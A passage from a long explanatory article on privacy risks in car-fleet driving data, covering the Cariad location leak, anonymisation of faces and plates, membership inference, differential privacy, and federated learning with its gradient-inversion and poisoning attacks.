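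The statement does not contradict the main finding. The CCC did combine the datasets, and an intelligence service would have had more time and money to do the same. Cariad's own restraint protected customers only from Cariad. The claim that nobody else had access is harder to judge because it depends on the company's own records, and heise online noted at the time that the analysis was still under way. Cariad also told customers that they did not need to do anything. They could have done little anyway, because past parking locations, unlike a leaked password, cannot be changed.

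### How much coarser data helped

The harm differed among the four brands. Positions were precise to about 10 cm for VW and Seat, but only to about 10 km for Audi and Skoda, which CarExpert's *Data from 800,000 Volkswagen EVs exposed after security lapse* calls "less problematic". Computing's *Volkswagen leak exposes data of 800,000 EV owners* also gives a figure of up to 10 km for those two brands.

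A square with sides of 10 cm is smaller than a car's tyre, while one with sides of 10 km covers ten billion times the area and may contain a whole town. With 300,000 affected cars in Germany, the larger square would contain an average of 84 of them. Someone reading the coarse data could tell that a car had spent Tuesday in Hamburg, but not whether it had stopped at a clinic or the supermarket next door.

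Coarse location data do not make a driver anonymous. Someone who lives in a thinly populated area and works 200 km away may be the only person whose home and workplace fall within a particular pair of 10 km squares. If the store also contains the owner's name, nobody needs to work out who the driver is, but reduced precision still limits how much the trace reveals about that person. This matters because most of the threats that Der Spiegel described require knowing the exact building.

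Cariad's stated purpose makes the precise data difficult to justify. Batteries age differently in hot and cold places, but a location accurate to 10 km is enough to look up the weather, and the company evidently managed with coarse positions for two of its brands. It may have had other reasons for recording the rest so precisely, such as finding individual charging points, but even that would not require accuracy to 10 cm. BornCity's *VW data leak* reports that the CCC found the group had also kept movement data over long periods. A record covering months reveals much more than a few precise positions from one night.

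### The investigation since then

Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, handled the case. On 12 June 2025, he presented his annual report to a committee of the state parliament. According to the minutes, one of the members, Weippert, called the leak one of the most serious data protection failures of the year and asked whether Volkswagen still recorded locations to within 10 cm. Lehmkemper replied that the case was still open and that he could disclose little about it (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 78. Sitzung*, 2025).

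He thought Volkswagen was cooperating closely and openly, and that the data had been harder to obtain than the CCC made it look in its presentation. The company had hired outside forensic experts, whose work his technical staff would check. He also thought it would be difficult to fine the company because it had reported the breach promptly, and German law protects companies that do so.

LfD Niedersachsen's report on the following year, *31. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, contains no decision on the Volkswagen leak. It reports fines totalling about €705,000 across the state for offences such as unlawful video surveillance and processing data without a legal basis, but none for the leak. *Bußgelder in Höhe von 705.000 Euro nach DSGVO in Niedersachsen* (2026) gives further details of these fines. An authority can also close a case with a warning or no penalty, so the lack of a fine does not show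 that the investigation is still running.

Volkswagen also planned to collect images from customers' cars to improve its driver assistance. On the evidence available by the end of 2024, the programme was unconnected with the leak, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *30. Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*. The company had approached the data protection authorities in advance. Lehmkemper told the committee that for the first use, recognising traffic signs, the cars would send single images instead of video, and software in the car would obscure everything it had not recognised as a sign. The keys to that image store could still leak in the same way as Cariad's, but an intruder who used them should find mostly pictures of signs.

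### Employees with permission to look

People have to open recordings to label them, so some leaks involve no technical fault. In April 2023 Reuters published *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, based on interviews with nine former employees. They said groups of staff shared clips from customers' car cameras on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle.

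This case is more relevant to training data than the Volkswagen leak, because Tesla employed many people to label such recordings for its driving software. Tesla told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous, but seven of the former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made, which might reveal the owner's home. An annotator doesn't need the location to draw a box around a cyclist, so Tesla could have hidden it from most staff without affecting their work.

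The former employees spoke anonymously, and Reuters did not obtain any of the shared clips or establish whether the practice continued after 2022. The clips may not have left the company, but that may make little difference to the person in the recording if a stranger watches it.

Tesla's second incident became public a month later, when the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on the "Tesla Files", about 100 gigabytes of internal documents that it had received from insiders. The files were business records rather than a collection of camera clips, and they included employees' personal details and thousands of customer complaints about problems with the driver-assistance system, such as unexpected acceleration and braking. Tesla later notified 75,735 people about the leak and blamed two former employees. The public had a legitimate interest in the safety complaints, but the leak also exposed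 personal details that were irrelevant to road safety.

Location data are open to the same kind of misuse. Xie and colleagues cite reports that Uber employees used the company's data to track celebrities. Encryption does not stop an employee whose job includes access to the decrypted data. Companies can limit each employee to the clips for an assigned task, prevent copying and log every viewing. The log helps only if someone checks it, and many checks would detect misuse only after the employee had seen the clip.

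### Contractors and the cameras of other companies

Hiring a contractor exposes recordings to more people whom the manufacturer has never met. The clearest public example involves robot vacuum cleaners. Guo (2022), in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*, traced pictures that workers in Venezuela had posted in private online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent images from test robots to the labelling company Scale AI, which distributed the work to people in other countries. The people filmed had agreed to take part in product development, but they probably did not expect pictures of their bathrooms to reach social media.

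Carmakers use the same kind of labelling chain, and Scale AI built much of its early business on driving data. Workers can still photograph a screen even if their contract forbids sharing images, as iRobot's did. Cropping the images is more dependable. A contractor labelling a traffic light can be sent only the part of the frame that contains the light, with the pavement cropped out.

In 2025, a hacker broke into Nexar, an American dashcam company, and gained access to terabytes of its customers' recordings. *This Company Turned Dashcams into 'Virtual CCTV Cameras'* (404 Media, 2025) describes one clip of a parent soothing a baby and another that appeared to show a driver heading towards CIA headquarters. Nexar also sells images from its network to other organisations, so the recordings are used for more than drivers' own insurance claims.

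A break-in of this kind exposes every recording the company has kept, so how long it keeps them matters as much as how well it protects them. Suppose 100,000 cars each upload one clip a week. If the manufacturer keeps everything, an intruder at the end of the first year finds 5.2 million clips. If it deletes each clip after 30 days, the intruder finds about 430,000. Early deletion is unattractive to engineers because they want to reuse old recordings to train each new version of the network and may need them to trace data poisoning.

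## Anonymised recordings and what a trained model can reveal

A manufacturer that keeps recordings for years can reduce the harm of a leak by hiding the faces and number plates in them, as BMW's cars do before upload. But no tool finds every face, and other details can still identify people. The trained network may also retain traces of the recordings after the manufacturer deletes them.

### Finding and hiding faces and plates

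Most anonymisation tools use a detection network trained on labelled faces and licence plates. The tool draws a box around each one it detects and blurs the area inside, replacing every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels nearby. Small plates and faces behind glass are the easiest to miss.

Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, built a tool from general-purpose models instead. It processes each frame as follows:

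1. A model that responds to text prompts finds people, faces and vehicles.
2. The same model searches an enlarged image of each vehicle for plates and occupants.
3. A second model fits a three-dimensional body to each person and estimates which way the head is facing. The tool blurs the head unless it is turned well away from the camera.
4. The tool paints plates white, because someone might recover blurred characters by combining several frames.
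5. If the developer wants synthetic faces, an image generator paints a new face over the blur in the same pose.

The team labelled 300 frames of its own recordings by hand and counted a face or plate as protected if a tool covered at least 80% of its box.

| Tool | Faces protected | Plates protected |
|---|---|---|
| Buettner and colleagues' tool | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| deface | 96.6% | Does not look for plates |
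| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% |
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% |

The team also tuned its tool on these recordings, which gave it an advantage. On PP4AV, a public collection of road scenes not used in the tuning, the tool protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates. EgoBlur's low scores are partly due to its strict default setting. With a looser setting, it protected 60% of faces and 64% of plates.

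A miss rate of a few per cent matters more in video than in single images. Suppose that a tool misses a passer-by's face in 3% of frames at random, and that she is in view for three seconds at ten frames a second. The chance that at least one frame shows her face is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

Misses tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably lower. Buettner and colleagues plan to add software that tracks her from frame to frame, which could fill in many of the gaps.

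Their tool takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, or 15 minutes for a 30-second clip at ten frames a second. This speed is practical on a server but not in a car, so the original clip would have to leave the car before it could be anonymised.

### What still identifies people

When Buettner and colleagues blurred faces only lightly, a face-recognition program matched about half of them to the original images. In the team's own recordings, the program matched 4.0% of faces after the tool's normal blur and 6.2% after they were replaced with synthetic faces. With an earlier method of generating synthetic faces, it matched 64.9%. This was partly because that method missed 38 of the 225 faces, but the program also matched 58% of the faces that were replaced.

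In that test, the attacker already had the original frames. The team also tried matching faces to images taken five frames later, which is closer to how a stranger might identify someone. The program matched 2.5% of blurred faces, 6.8% of synthetic ones and only 18.6% of unaltered ones. The rate for unaltered faces was low because they were small and badly aligned, so a better program might identify more people in all three groups.

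A person's clothing, build and gait remain visible after their face is removed. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues replaced whole bodies with synthetic ones in randomly coloured clothes. They then trained a program to recognise people in surveillance images. Its top match was correct for 62.4% of the original images and 16.9% of the altered ones. Random guessing among the 700 people would be correct about 0.14% of the time, so pose, build and background still revealed a lot about identity.

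The surroundings can identify people too. Aufschläger and colleagues searched 1,525 street images from Cityscapes, a public dataset recorded mainly in Germany, for clues that ordinary face and plate detectors ignore. Their system flagged 1,107 possible clues, mostly markings on vehicles and text on signs, along with some windows that showed the inside of a building. Nobody checked these against human judgement, so some may be harmless. The system took over two minutes per image. At that speed, one machine would need more than four years to process a million images.

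The place and time of a recording are harder to remove because engineers need them, and blurring a face may not hide the identity of someone unlocking the door at a known address. Deleting the coordinates may not hide the location either. Aufschläger and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, with access to web search, located photographs of people at private homes with a median error of 1.09 km.

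### Whether anonymised images make worse detectors

Blurring faces in training images could be dangerous if it made a network worse at detecting pedestrians whose faces are visible. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) investigated this in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* by training networks on altered images and testing them on unaltered ones. They used Cityscapes and BDD100K, a collection of American road scenes. They measured performance by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a network finds more people with fewer false alarms.

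| Change to the training images | Score for people, Cityscapes | Score for people, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Synthetic faces | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Blurred bodies | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic bodies | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Changing the faces made almost no difference, probably because few were visible. A face detector found faces on only 25% of the labelled people in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K. By contrast, a network trained on images with whole bodies blurred almost stopped recognising real people, and one trained on synthetic bodies still lost between two-fifths and three-fifths of its score. Changing whole bodies would hide clothing and build, but it makes the images unsuitable for training a pedestrian detector, at least with the image generators of 2023.

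A larger test supports the result for faces. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) altered faces and plates in 100,000 images from 14 European countries. One detector scored 30.2 on the original images, 30.2 when the faces and plates were blurred, and 30.3 when they were replaced with synthetic ones. A second scored between 33.6 and 33.7 on all three versions. These scores cover vehicles and bicycles as well as pedestrians. *R-LiViT* (Mirlach, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also found no effect on common detectors, but its cameras stood 4.5 metres above the road, where most faces appear small anyway.

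Faces matter more when a network has to predict what a pedestrian will do. Hukkelås and Lindseth also trained a network to locate body parts, including the eyes and nose, in everyday photographs. Blurring the faces cut its score from 65.2 to 53.5, while synthetic faces cut it only to 60.6. A developer who wants to detect whether a pedestrian has seen the car therefore has a reason to prefer synthetic faces, despite the slightly higher risk of re-identification.

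### Membership inference

Once training is over, an outsider can try to find out whether a particular recording was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined this attack, called membership inference, for someone who can query a model but not look inside it. It works because a network usually has a lower loss on examples it was trained on. In its simplest form, the attacker guesses that a recording x with label y was in the training data if

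ℓ(f(x; w), y) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Suppose that a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95 on a frame from its training data and 0.80 on a similar frame that it has never seen. The losses are 0.05 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them. In practice the two groups overlap heavily, because some new frames are easy and some training frames remain hard.

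How useful the guesses are depends on how many recordings the attacker tests. Take an attack that flags 10% of members (recordings from the training data) and 1% of all others. If the attacker runs it on 1,000 members and 1,000,000 others, it flags 100 members and 10,000 others. The share of flagged recordings that really are members is

100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

About one in 100 of the attack's flags is therefore correct. If the attacker instead had a single clip and good reason to think there was a 50% chance that the manufacturer had used it, a flag from the same attack would be correct ten times out of 11. Membership inference is therefore a poor way to search video from a whole city, but it could help settle a dispute about one recording.

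The attacker must already have the recording, so a successful attack reveals only that the company used it to train its model. That can still be sensitive, for example if the recording came from a car parked at a clinic. The attack could also help someone show that a company trained on a recording without permission.

Researchers have tested such attacks on two kinds of network that driving systems use. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank image and trained a second network to recognise the pattern that training examples produce. This attack correctly identified whether an image had been used in training about 71% of the time for one detector and 67% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

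*Segmentations-Leak* (He, Rahimian and colleagues, 2019) attacks networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It reports AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random training image a higher score than a random image from outside the training set. Methods borrowed from image classification reached 62% to 67%, and the paper's own attack did better by looking at where in the image the losses were high. The middle of the road was useless for this because networks label it correctly whether or not they have seen the image before.

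Both teams trained on far fewer images than a manufacturer would, and small datasets are easier to memorise, so the rates for commercial systems may be lower. However, a common safety measure may raise them. Networks hardened against adversarial examples, such as altered stop signs, leak more about their training data, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

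The highest rates come from vision-language-action models. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the movement a model produced with the one in the recording. On OpenVLA, this comparison flagged 70% of members and 1% of others. In the example above, it would flag 700 members and 10,000 others, so about one flag in 15 would be correct.

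However, Peng and colleagues tested robot arms, and they fine-tuned the models on small sets of demonstrations that each model saw many times. A model trained once on millions of varied drives should be harder to attack. A carmaker that repeatedly fine-tunes a pretrained model on a few thousand rare scenes would be closer to the test conditions.

### Recovering training scenes from a model

Model inversion is a more ambitious attack that tries to reconstruct part of the training data, such as a face, from the trained model. In one version, the attacker chooses an output y and searches for the input that suits it best:

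x* = the x that minimises ℓ(f(x; w), y)

If a network has learned to recognise named employees, a model inversion attack on one name may produce an image that resembles that person. A pedestrian detector uses the same label for everyone, so the attack would at best produce a generic pedestrian. A related attack, gradient inversion, uses the updates that cars send during federated learning.

The kind of output a model produces also limits what it can reveal. A detector returns the corners of a box, a class and a confidence score for each object, so no query makes it return a picture of a face. A video world model returns whole frames, so if it has memorised a training scene, it could reproduce that scene for anyone who uses it.

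Other video generators do memorise training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) shows training clips of people that a generator reproduced without any prompt. In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a membership test for text-to-video models. Software writes a caption for a video, the model generates new videos from the caption, and the attacker checks how closely they match the original and each other. The AUC was 83% for one model and 97% for another. For models that answer questions about videos, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC only in the high 60s.

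The evidence on whether driving world models memorise their training data is thin. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) reports no sign of copying when generated frames were compared with the most similar training frames. But the model had at most 5.4 million weights and learned from 24,930 frames, and larger models have more capacity to memorise. The comparison also used the model's ordinary output, whereas an attacker would search for memorised scenes.

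A model could be more likely to memorise scenes that recur in its training data, and a fleet that passes the same houses every day records many nearly identical scenes. Anonymising the recordings before training would help, because a model trained only on blurred images of a face cannot reproduce the original. The model could still reproduce the house, the car in the drive and any face that the anonymisation tool missed.

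### Differential privacy

Blurring protects only what the software finds. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any single example, whatever the example shows. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let A be a training program that includes some randomness. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

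Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the two datasets produce almost the same range of models. The number δ is a small allowance for failure.

This also limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead the attacker to flag a given recording, the chance of a flag when the recording was in the training data is at most e^ε times the chance when it was not, plus δ. The attack that flagged 10% of members and 1% of others would be impossible with ε below ln 10 (about 2.3) and negligible δ, because it flagged members ten times as often. With ε = 1 and the same 1% of others flagged, it could flag at most 2.7% of members.

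Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step. The program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise to their sum before dividing by the number of examples, B, and adjusting the weights.

Both changes reduce accuracy. The average of the shrunken gradients has a length of at most C. If the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of C for each of d weights, its length after averaging is about

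C × √d / B

For a network with 25 million weights and batches of 1,000 examples, this is 5C, or five times the largest possible signal. Training can still work because the noise partly cancels out over many steps and larger batches reduce it. But the network learns less from the same data.

Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare scenes. A network tends to get an overturned lorry or a child in a wheelchair wrong at first, which produces a large gradient that the program then shrinks. If only a handful of examples show such a scene, the added noise can outweigh their contribution. A network that detected such scenes reliably because of one or two recordings would violate the privacy guarantee. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure accuracy on rare scenes separately.

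The guarantee is also weaker than it looks if each "example" is a single frame. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 per frame weakens to ε = 3 for someone who appears in 30 frames. The developer can treat a whole clip as one example instead, but if many cars film the same commuter, that person still appears in many clips.

He et al. tried several defences on their street-scene models and found some that reduced the leakage with little effect on accuracy. These may be enough for some networks, but they lack a mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might defeat them.

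### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it covers a trained model depends on whether the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

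The EDPB sets no numerical limit, and authorities decide case by case. They can ask for the developer's records, including how it selected and anonymised the training data and how well the model resisted membership inference, inversion and similar attacks. A pedestrian detector trained on well-blurred images should have a good chance of being judged anonymous. The developer of a world model trained on unblurred street video would have much more to prove, and the few published tests of such models would not help it much.

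When someone asks a manufacturer to erase their data, the manufacturer has to deal with the stored recordings, and the request can extend to the trained model unless the model is anonymous. The surest response is to retrain the model without the person's recording, but doing this for every request is expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to remove a recording's influence with a little further training, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. A membership inference test that finds nothing is weak evidence, because even a good attack misses many of the recordings used in training.

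The opinion also considers models that a developer trained on unlawfully collected data:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. Authorities judge this case by case.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first have made an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. This matters to carmakers that start from a supplier's pretrained model.
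- If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect later use. The company must still follow the GDPR for any new personal data that the model processes, such as live images of pedestrians.

Anonymity does not excuse unlawful collection of the original recordings. An authority can still fine the developer or order it to delete them, and where that would not be enough, the EDPB accepts that the order could extend to the model itself. According to CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), the French data protection authority's response to a public consultation, developers who rely on their own "legitimate interest" to justify training must also weigh risks that emerge only once people use the model, if those risks stem from how they built it.

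## Training in the vehicles instead of centrally

A manufacturer can avoid building a large store of recordings by training the network in the cars. In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights, called a model update. An intruder who got into the server, as the CCC did with Cariad's storage, would find models and updates instead of video. But an update can still reveal recordings, and the manufacturer can no longer see the data its cars train on.

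### Federated averaging

Google first used federated learning to improve word prediction on phone keyboards. Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe how the most common method, federated averaging, works for cars. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights, w, to a group of cars.
2. Each car k trains the network on its own nₖ recordings and ends up with slightly different weights, wₖ.
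3. The car sends back its update, Δₖ = wₖ − w.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to cars with more recordings, and adds the result to the old weights.

With n as the total number of recordings in the group, the last step is

w ← w + Σ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Suppose a car with 300 recordings raises one weight by 0.4 and a car with 100 recordings lowers it by 0.2. The server raises the weight by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25. The process then repeats with the new weights.

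If every car takes a single training step on all its recordings, the result is the same as one step of central training on the combined data. Cars usually take many steps before sending an update, to reduce communication. Each car's network then adapts to the roads that car drives on, and the average of these networks may not work well on any of those roads.

Researchers often present federated learning as a way to save bandwidth, but it could use more than a programme that uploads a few selected clips. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) puts a car's sensor data at 20 to 40 terabytes a day and a possible mobile connection at about 4 megabits per second. At that speed, uploading 20 terabytes would take over a year, while an update for one of the paper's detectors, which has 68 million weights, would take about nine minutes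 if each weight occupies four bytes. But manufacturers don't upload everything. The update is about 273 megabytes, as much as 55 clips of five megabytes each, and the car has to send a new one every round.

### Accuracy compared with central training

*Deep Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of federated training. It introduced FADNet, a small network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image, and divided the training data among 11 simulated participants. On Udacity, a dataset from real roads, FADNet's error was 0.142 with central training and 0.151 with federated training through a server. Always predicting the same angle gave an error of 0.209. The error of an older network, DroNet, rose much more with federated training, from 0.110 to 0.176.

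In the Carla driving simulator, federated training appeared to help, cutting FADNet's error from 0.303 to 0.211. Central training could use the same recordings, so a gain this large probably reflects differences in how the team ran the training. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results, including an error of 0.107 on Udacity, from a version without a server, in which participants exchange weights directly with their neighbours. In a real fleet, this would expose a car's updates to other cars.

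Cherukuri and colleagues tested newer networks on object detection. They divided KITTI and nuScenes among four simulated cars each and BDD100K among eight, with uneven shares. These are the average precision scores for one detector, YOLOv8:

| Dataset | Central | Federated, server waits for every car | Federated, server uses updates as they arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
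| BDD100K | 61.4 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
| nuScenes | 56.3 | 60.6 | 41.8 |

The middle column makes federated learning look better than it should, because each federated car trained for ten rounds of three passes through its data, while the central network made only ten passes. With three times as much training, federated learning matched but did not beat the central network on BDD100K, which has the most varied weather and lighting of the datasets the team studied in detail.

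The last column is closer to real fleet conditions, since cars are often parked or out of range when the server requests an update. When the server doesn't wait for slower cars, the faster ones dominate the average, and the score on BDD100K fell by about 16 points. The team trained this method for only ten rounds, so longer training might recover some of the loss. Eight simulated cars with thousands of labelled images each are also a poor model of a million cars with a few useful clips each.

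Training needs far more memory than driving does. With images 960 pixels wide and batches of 32, YOLOv8 used about 50 gigabytes of graphics memory. Batches of four cut this to about 8 gigabytes, but the BDD100K score dropped from 66.7 to 62.9. The team ran all its simulated cars in turn on one data-centre processor, so a car's own computer, which also has to drive, may handle less training.

### Labels without annotators

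Driving produces some training labels automatically. FADNet learns from the steering angle, which a car can record. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict the path ahead, using labels from the recording car's satellite positioning and motion sensors. A video world model would also suit this arrangement, because its label is the next frame.

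Object labels, such as a box drawn around a child, are harder to obtain. Cherukuri and colleagues gave their simulated cars images from public datasets, in which annotators had already drawn the boxes. Nobody has labelled the recordings in a customer's car, and sending them to a labelling firm would defeat the purpose of keeping them there. The car could use a larger network to draft labels, but no person would correct them. Cherukuri and colleagues mention semi-supervised methods, which combine a small labelled collection with many unlabelled recordings. The manufacturer could produce the labelled collection with its own test cars, and it would need a similar central collection for validation anyway. Federated learning therefore reduces the amount of data held centrally but probably doesn't eliminate the need for central storage.

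There is little sign that manufacturers train their driving software this way. Garg and colleagues reported in 2024 that Toyota and Ford were exploring federated learning for tasks such as object detection and predicting turn signals, but the research papers they cite do not show that either company uses it in customers' cars. Tesla's and BMW's fleet-learning programmes send recordings to the manufacturer.

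### Gradient inversion

An update depends on the recordings that produced it, so someone who has the update can look for images that would have produced the same one. This is gradient inversion. The attacker is usually whoever controls the server, because the attack requires the network's weights as well as the update. In the most common version, the attacker starts with random noise, works out what gradient that image would give, compares it with the gradient from the car, and adjusts the image to make the two more alike. After thousands of adjustments the noise may turn into the original picture. In symbols, the attacker looks for

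x* = the x that minimises D(∇ℓ(x), g) + λR(x)

Here g is the gradient from the car, and D measures how far the image's gradient is from g. R penalises images that don't look natural, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, measured when such image reconstruction works. The reconstructions were worse with larger batches, sharper images, and more complex or already well-trained networks. Reconstructing even one image from a 50-layer network was harder than reconstructing 64 at once from an 18-layer one.

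The team also proved a limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values in each image. The pictures in many successful attacks are 32 pixels square, or 3,072 values in colour. A BDD100K frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million. For one image, the limit is

√(2,764,800 / 3,072) = 30

times as large for the road scene, if everything else is equal. The proof assumes a much simpler search problem than a real network presents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much harder road images are.

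Taking several training steps before reporting also protects the car. If it trains on ten batches of eight images, the attacker has to recover 80 images from an update no larger than one made from eight. *AGIC* (2022) describes this difficulty. Guo and colleagues tested it on the small pictures, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect copy. An attacker who treated the update as a single gradient scored 0.13 to 0.23, while one who knew the local training settings and imitated them scored 0.30 to 0.53. A manufacturer would know these settings because it writes the training program.

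Another kind of attack recovers images without a search. Suppose each neuron in a network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and a number called a bias, and passes the total on only if it is positive. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c × x, where x is the image and c is some number. The gradient for its bias is c, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact image.

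When several images activate the same neuron, the division gives a useless mixture of them. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) get around this by first recovering the images that are the only ones to activate a particular neuron. They subtract those images' contribution from the gradient, then look for neurons where only one image now remains, and repeat. From a single gradient, and without any tampering by the server, this recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rate was 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256.

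This result depends on conditions that a driving network may not meet. Each participant took one training step on an untrained network whose first layer connected every pixel to every neuron. Camera networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, as do FADNet and Garg and colleagues' network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and multi-step training to future work. They also found that unusual images, often darker than the rest, leaked first. If the same were true of road data, the rare scenes that engineers most want would be the most exposed.

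*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) extends exact reconstruction to networks that begin with convolutional layers. The method relies on the batch being much smaller than the number of classes, so that most classes depend on one image. That holds for a classifier with a thousand classes but not for a road-object detector with ten. There is little direct evidence on detectors, and *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents what it describes as the first test on them, noting that earlier work on images focused almost entirely on classifiers.

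A server that breaks the rules can do more. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that adds a specially designed layer to the front of the network, and it recovered 61 of 64 ImageNet images from batches of 64. They consider such attacks impractical because the participants can detect the change. But in a car, the manufacturer also writes the software that would check for it. The check could stop an intruder who has taken over the server, but it would not protect the owner from the manufacturer.

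The risk is therefore highest when a car trains on a few small images, takes one step and sends the exact result. Larger batches reduce the risk but need memory the car may lack. More local steps also reduce it but increase drift. Adding random noise to the update, the approach behind differential privacy, also makes the match less exact but lowers accuracy. Developers have to add enough noise to protect everything the car sends, since attackers can also combine updates from several rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

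Sending smaller updates only partly protects privacy. Developers often adapt a large pretrained model by training a small set of additional weights, so the cars need to send only those. Guo and colleagues recovered low-resolution pictures from such updates, but not high-resolution ones. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) warns that these updates may contain information about where a car went, how someone drove it and who was inside.

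### Poisoned updates

The attack on lidar detection described earlier assumed that contributors label their own data, an assumption that becomes realistic in federated learning. Someone who controls a car's computer can change the recordings, the labels or the update itself, and the server receives only the update.

Plain averaging offers no protection. Take ten cars with equal amounts of data, and look at the change each reports for one weight. Nine honest cars report +1 and a malicious one reports −50. The average is

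(9 × 1 − 50) / 10 = −4.1

One car has reversed the direction of training for the whole fleet. The median, which is the middle value of the sorted reports, is still +1. So is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging. Such methods are called robust averaging. The server should also limit how many recordings a car can report. If nine cars report 1,000 each and the attacker reports 10,000, the attacker's update gets more than half the total weight.

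Robust averaging can also discard useful knowledge. Suppose eight of ten cars have driven only in sunshine and report 0 for a weight that helps in snow, while two have driven in snow and report +5. The mean is +1, but the median is 0, so using the median discards what the network could have learned from the two cars that drove in snow.

An attacker can also send an update that does not stand out. Garg and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated cars, four of them malicious, on road images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. The server picked ten cars at random for each of 30 rounds, so each round had about a 70% chance of including at least one malicious car. One attack trained a harmful model while keeping its weights close to those of an honest one. Without a defence, it raised the error from about 3 to hundreds of billions. A trimmed mean left the error above three million. Krum, which keeps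 only the update most similar to the others, held it to 5.4. The best single defence, which tried each update on the server's own test images and rejected those with the worst results, kept the error at 3.0.

No manufacturer would release a network with an error in the millions, so this attack amounts to sabotage of the training. The team's second attack was a backdoor, in which the malicious cars added a red square to 30% of their images and changed the correct path for those images so that its far end turned right. None of the six defences tested fully removed it. Checking updates on clean images was not enough because a backdoored update performs well on them, and comparing updates with each other also fell short because most of the attacker's data was unaltered.

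The backdoor's measured effect was modest. Without a defence, the average error rose from 3.19 on ordinary images to 3.52 on images with the square. Garg and colleagues do not report how the square affects a clean network's error, so the backdoor may not account for the whole increase. In one of their photographs, a person holds up a screen showing the trigger and the predicted path veers right, but they did not let the network steer. Four hijacked cars in 40 is also a large share. In a fleet of a million, that would be 100,000 cars, which is more plausible through a software flaw than through malicious owners.

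Work outside driving suggests that a backdoor can keep working after the malicious participants have left. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one such attack, called Chameleon. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) tested false labels in vehicle networks that learn to detect threats rather than to drive. The attack grew stronger as the number of corrupted participants increased.

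### Hiding updates and inspecting them

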